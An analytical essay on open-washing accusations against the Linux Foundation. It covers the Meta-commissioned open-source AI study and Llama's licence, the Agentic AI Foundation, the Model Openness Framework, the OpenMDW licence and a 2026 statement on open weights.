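Critics accuse the Linux Foundation of helping companies with open-washing. To support this, they must show that someone describes a product as open when it is not, and that the Foundation's name makes the description easier to believe. They must also show that this causes harm, either by misleading people or by giving a company an advantage it does not deserve, such as lighter regulation.

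The accusation fits a 2025 study of open-source AI much better than it fits the launch of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) later that year. Meta commissioned the study and used it to promote its Llama models.

### The study Meta commissioned

The Foundation published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, by Anna Hermansen and Cailean Osborne, in May 2025. It reviewed academic and industry research and added the Foundation's own data, according to Jackson (2025) in *Open Source AI*. It reported that two-thirds of organisations surveyed thought open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary models, a figure that measures opinion rather than actual costs.

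The study's most quoted figure covers open-source software in general, not AI specifically. In *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, Nagle (2025) explained that he and two co-authors had estimated that companies would spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now if open source did not exist. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* nevertheless reported that organisations using closed AI models could expect to spend about three and a half times more on software than those using open ones. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) gave the figure correctly, but included it in a list of what open-source AI does for businesses.

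The study's finding that 89% of organisations using AI use open source has a similar problem. Meta's *New research*, a paid message on the news site Axios, describes the 89% as organisations with "some form of open source technology in their AI infrastructure". That wording would include a company that rents a closed model and also runs PyTorch. Nagle, the Foundation's advising chief economist, put the share of companies actively using open models lower, at about 63%.

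Meta used the study to promote Llama. It opened its announcement by saying that the Foundation's research showed how "open source AI models, like Llama" were driving economic growth. The Axios message cited the Foundation's research and described Llama, with 1.2 billion downloads, as becoming the industry standard. Meta and the Foundation presented the findings together in Washington on 21 May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Roundtable* (2025). Meta disclosed that it had commissioned the work, so readers could take that into account. But the advertising is good evidence that Meta expected the Foundation's name to help promote Llama.

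### Why Llama is not open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has objected to Llama's licence since 2023. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it identified two conflicts with the Open Source Definition. Llama 2's licence limited commercial use by the largest companies, and Meta's policy banned the model from several fields. The definition forbids such bans because nobody can predict which uses will matter. The OSI gave the example of the Linux kernel, which engineers have put into medical devices and rockets.

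Later versions kept these restrictions and added others. The Open Source Initiative found in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the Llama 3 licences denied users the freedom to run the model for any purpose, discriminated against some users and restricted the fields in which it could be used. It also objected that Meta had excluded people in the European Union. In Llama 4's licence, this exclusion applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The largest companies still need Meta's permission to use the models.

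Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, told ITPro that Llama was not open source "whatever definition you chose to use". She complained that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged this, but she called Meta's work on Llama a step in the right direction.

Brock argued that the label matters because regulators such as the EU exempt developers of "open source" AI from some obligations. The Decoder had reported in 2024 that the EU's AI Act made exceptions for open-source models but contained conflicting definitions of them. A company could therefore benefit legally from loose use of the term. However, Brock gave no example of a regulator relying on the study, so this harm is plausible but not yet demonstrated. ITPro's mistake is firmer evidence that the study confused people, but the confusion was about costs rather than Llama's licence.

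Brock also said that the OSI was "accusing the Linux Foundation of supporting open washing". The OSI does not appear to have made this accusation publicly. Its statements on Llama criticise Meta. Its June 2025 newsletter, *On the side of the Open Source ecosystem* (Maffulli, 2025), linked to Jackson's article on the dispute without comment and listed the Foundation among the OSI's affiliates.

### The replies

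Neither Meta nor the Foundation seems to have answered Brock directly. Hermansen came closest, telling TFiR that definitions of open-source AI were still forming and that the Foundation, the OSI and others were trying to align theirs. Nagle defended the study's findings in June 2025, after the dispute had reached the press, but did not mention Llama's licence.

Hermansen was right that people disagree about what an open-source AI model must include, especially whether it must include training data. The objection to Llama does not depend on that disagreement, because Llama's licence bans certain uses, and the much older rules for open-source software do not allow such bans.

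It also conflicts with the study's own definition. According to Jackson, that definition comes from the Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF), which requires developers to release a model's architecture, parameters and documentation under permissive licences. Llama's licence is not permissive, so Meta was using the study to promote a model that did not meet the definition. Osborne had co-written the paper that introduced the MOF and so probably knew the rule. A sentence in the study or in Nagle's post could have clarified this.

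The Foundation continued to work with Meta on the subject. In February 2026 it announced a joint report on AI in India, which found that 76% of Indian start-ups used open-source AI (Linux Foundation, 2026).

### Open tools for closed models

The technology writer Brian Fagioli called the AAIF "smoke and mirrors" when it launched. Slashdot's *OpenAI Joins the Linux Foundation's New Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) quoted his argument that Anthropic, OpenAI and Block had donated "lightweight artifacts" instead of models or training data. He thought they had chosen the parts of their business that were safest to give away, and that the Foundation's involvement helped them claim to be transparent. He also suspected them of trying to control new standards before more open projects could compete.

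The donations were small. AGENTS.md is essentially a convention for a text file, and one Slashdot reader thought calling it a "standard" was a little grandiose.

A shared protocol can save a great deal of work even if it is simple and every model that uses it is closed. Suppose five AI applications each need to connect to 1,000 tools. Without a shared protocol, developers might have to write 5,000 separate connections. With one, each application and each tool needs to support the protocol once, for a total of 1,005 implementations. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in its launch announcement, and listed Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. A small company can therefore reach customers of all four products by writing one server.

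The term "open-washing" doesn't fit the donations well, because MCP, goose and AGENTS.md are open and the announcement did not describe Claude or ChatGPT as open source. Fagioli has a better case against the companies' image. In the announcement, Block's head of open source said the founders were "taking a stand for openness", and OpenAI's representative spoke of a more open future for agentic AI. As Fagioli pointed out, the AAIF's structure does not oblige members to open anything else. His suspicion about standards is more serious, but it concerns who governs the protocols and does not depend on anyone's use of the word "open".

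### How the Model Openness Framework works

The Foundation's strongest defence against the charge of open-washing is that it has published a method for detecting the practice. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complained in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers were falsely promoting many models as open source. They proposed grading models on completeness and openness, which people often confuse. Completeness is how much of the model and its supporting material the developer releases. Openness is whether the licence on each component lets people use, study, change and share it for any purpose.

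Each component is either open or not, so a licence that bans even one use is not open. LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell* recommends matching the licence to the material, with software licences for code, data licences for datasets and model parameters, and content licences for documents.

The MOF originally listed 16 components. By May 2026 there were 17, according to Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, a presentation by an IBM engineer who co-chairs the group behind the framework. A developer must release the following to reach each of the three classes:

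| Class | Required components | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Architecture, final parameters, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use and adapt the model, and build products on it |
| II: Open Tooling Model | Everything in Class III, plus evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model | Understand the training process and check benchmark claims |
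| I: Open Science Model | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, training datasets, data preprocessing code and intermediate parameters | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

A model card describes the model, and a data card describes the data used to build it. Intermediate parameters are copies of the weights saved during training, which let researchers study how the model developed.

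A model released on Llama's terms would not qualify for any class, even if the company published every document that Class III requires. Every class requires open parameters, and these would not be open because the licence bans some uses and requires the largest companies to ask permission. White and colleagues called BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, "source-available" because its licence also restricted use, although another rating system had classed it as open.

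Suppose a second company releases a model's architecture and final parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence and nothing else. Both components are open, but the release is too incomplete for Class III. It would qualify if the company added a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card, all under open licences. The company would not have to publish any training data or training code.

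The Model Openness Tool is an online questionnaire that applies the framework. According to LF AI & Data, the tool uses the answers to 16 questions about a model to calculate a score and assign one of three levels. Confusingly, level 3 is the most open, whereas the MOF's Class III is the least demanding. The results depend on honest answers, and a company that expects a bad grade can choose not to complete the questionnaire.

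### Training data and the OSI's definition

The OSI published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The definition requires that users have the same freedoms with an AI system as with open-source software. As Jackson explains, the developer must release the source code and parameters, along with enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer does not have to release the data itself.

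This puts the OSI's requirements roughly between the MOF's top two classes. A Class I model must come with its training datasets, which the OSI does not require. A Class II model comes with its training code, but it satisfies the OSI only if its documentation reveals enough about the training data. A Class III model can omit the training code, in which case it does not meet the OSI's requirements.

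The Foundation's study therefore applied the term "open source AI" to models that the OSI would reject. Under the MOF, a model that meets the study's requirements is only an "Open Model". That lower standard is defensible, since users can adapt and redistribute such a model without the data. The OSI also plans another version of its definition, so the matter is not settled.

### The OpenMDW licence

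Researchers who tried to follow the MOF struggled to choose licences for all the parts of a model. The Foundation responded in 2025 with OpenMDW, a single licence for models, data, documentation and software. Dolan (2026) set out its terms in *For Approval*, his submission of the licence to the OSI on the Foundation's behalf. Recipients may do what they like with the materials under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, but must keep the licence text and notices of origin if they pass the materials on. The licence does not restrict how people use the model's outputs.

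OpenMDW covers only what a developer chooses to release. A company can apply it to a model's weights while keeping the data and training code secret, so the licence ensures openness in the MOF's sense but not completeness.

Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped develop version 1.1, which the Foundation released on 28 May 2026. Dolan described one substantive change, made after feedback from corporate legal teams. Under version 1.0, people lost their rights if they sued, claiming that the model infringed a patent. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright, except for people who sue in response to a similar suit against them. For example, a novelist who used a model and then sued its developer for training it on her books would lose the right to use it.

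This clause became the main dispute in the OSI's review, which began on 13 August. Dolan replied that the OSI had approved a comparable provision before, in a licence from the library organisation OCLC. Richard Fontana of Red Hat objected to any special treatment. He argued that OpenMDW also covers ordinary software and that the OSI should not adopt a looser standard for an "AI license". In *For Approval*, Fontana (2026) quoted the lawyer McCoy Smith as saying that AI licences face the same test as others and must also meet the AI definition. The OSI had not announced a decision by the end of August 2026.

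The clause favours companies that develop models over authors who might sue them. But the licence is far less restrictive than Llama's, and the Foundation submitted it to the OSI, which it does not control. Dolan offered to accept that the OSI was the wrong forum if reviewers thought so.

Developers have begun to use OpenMDW. Dolan reported that NVIDIA had applied version 1.1 to 19 models and Arcee AI had moved six of its Trinity models to it. ByteDance and IBM had released models under version 1.0. On the licence's website, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers by the end of August. These releases are the best evidence that the Foundation's work on openness changes what companies do. Meta helped develop the licence, but Dolan's list of adopters included no Meta models.

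### The 2026 statement on open weights

In July 2026 the Linux Foundation announced in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that it had signed an open letter with Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and others, urging policymakers to encourage open models instead of restricting them. The Foundation also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-led group that develops tools for securing AI systems.

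The statement used terms more carefully than Meta did. It mostly referred to "open models" and "open weights", and kept "open source" for software. It argued that open weights make AI available to more organisations, increase competition and free users from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledged that nobody can recall weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace. Its best evidence was a recent attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which defenders could not respond to using closed models but managed to analyse with open ones. They needed a capable model they could run themselves, which open weights provide even if the training data stays secret.

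Many of the companies behind the statement stand to gain from it. NVIDIA sells chips that people use to run open models, and cheap models help firms that build products on them. But the Foundation was not speaking for all its members. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are platinum members of the AAIF, but none was an inaugural partner in the alliance. The Foundation also advised policymakers not to confuse distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs, with misappropriation, advice that is unlikely to please companies whose closed models rivals want to copy.

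NVIDIA and open-source developers have largely the same interests on regulation, so the statement does not show whose interests the Foundation would favor if they conflicted. It is more revealing that the statement did not ask the companies that signed the letter to publish their training data or code, and did not mention the MOF or OpenMDW. The Foundation defended open weights by citing the security record of open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. Weights are much harder to inspect, and White and colleagues had argued that full transparency also requires the training data and code.
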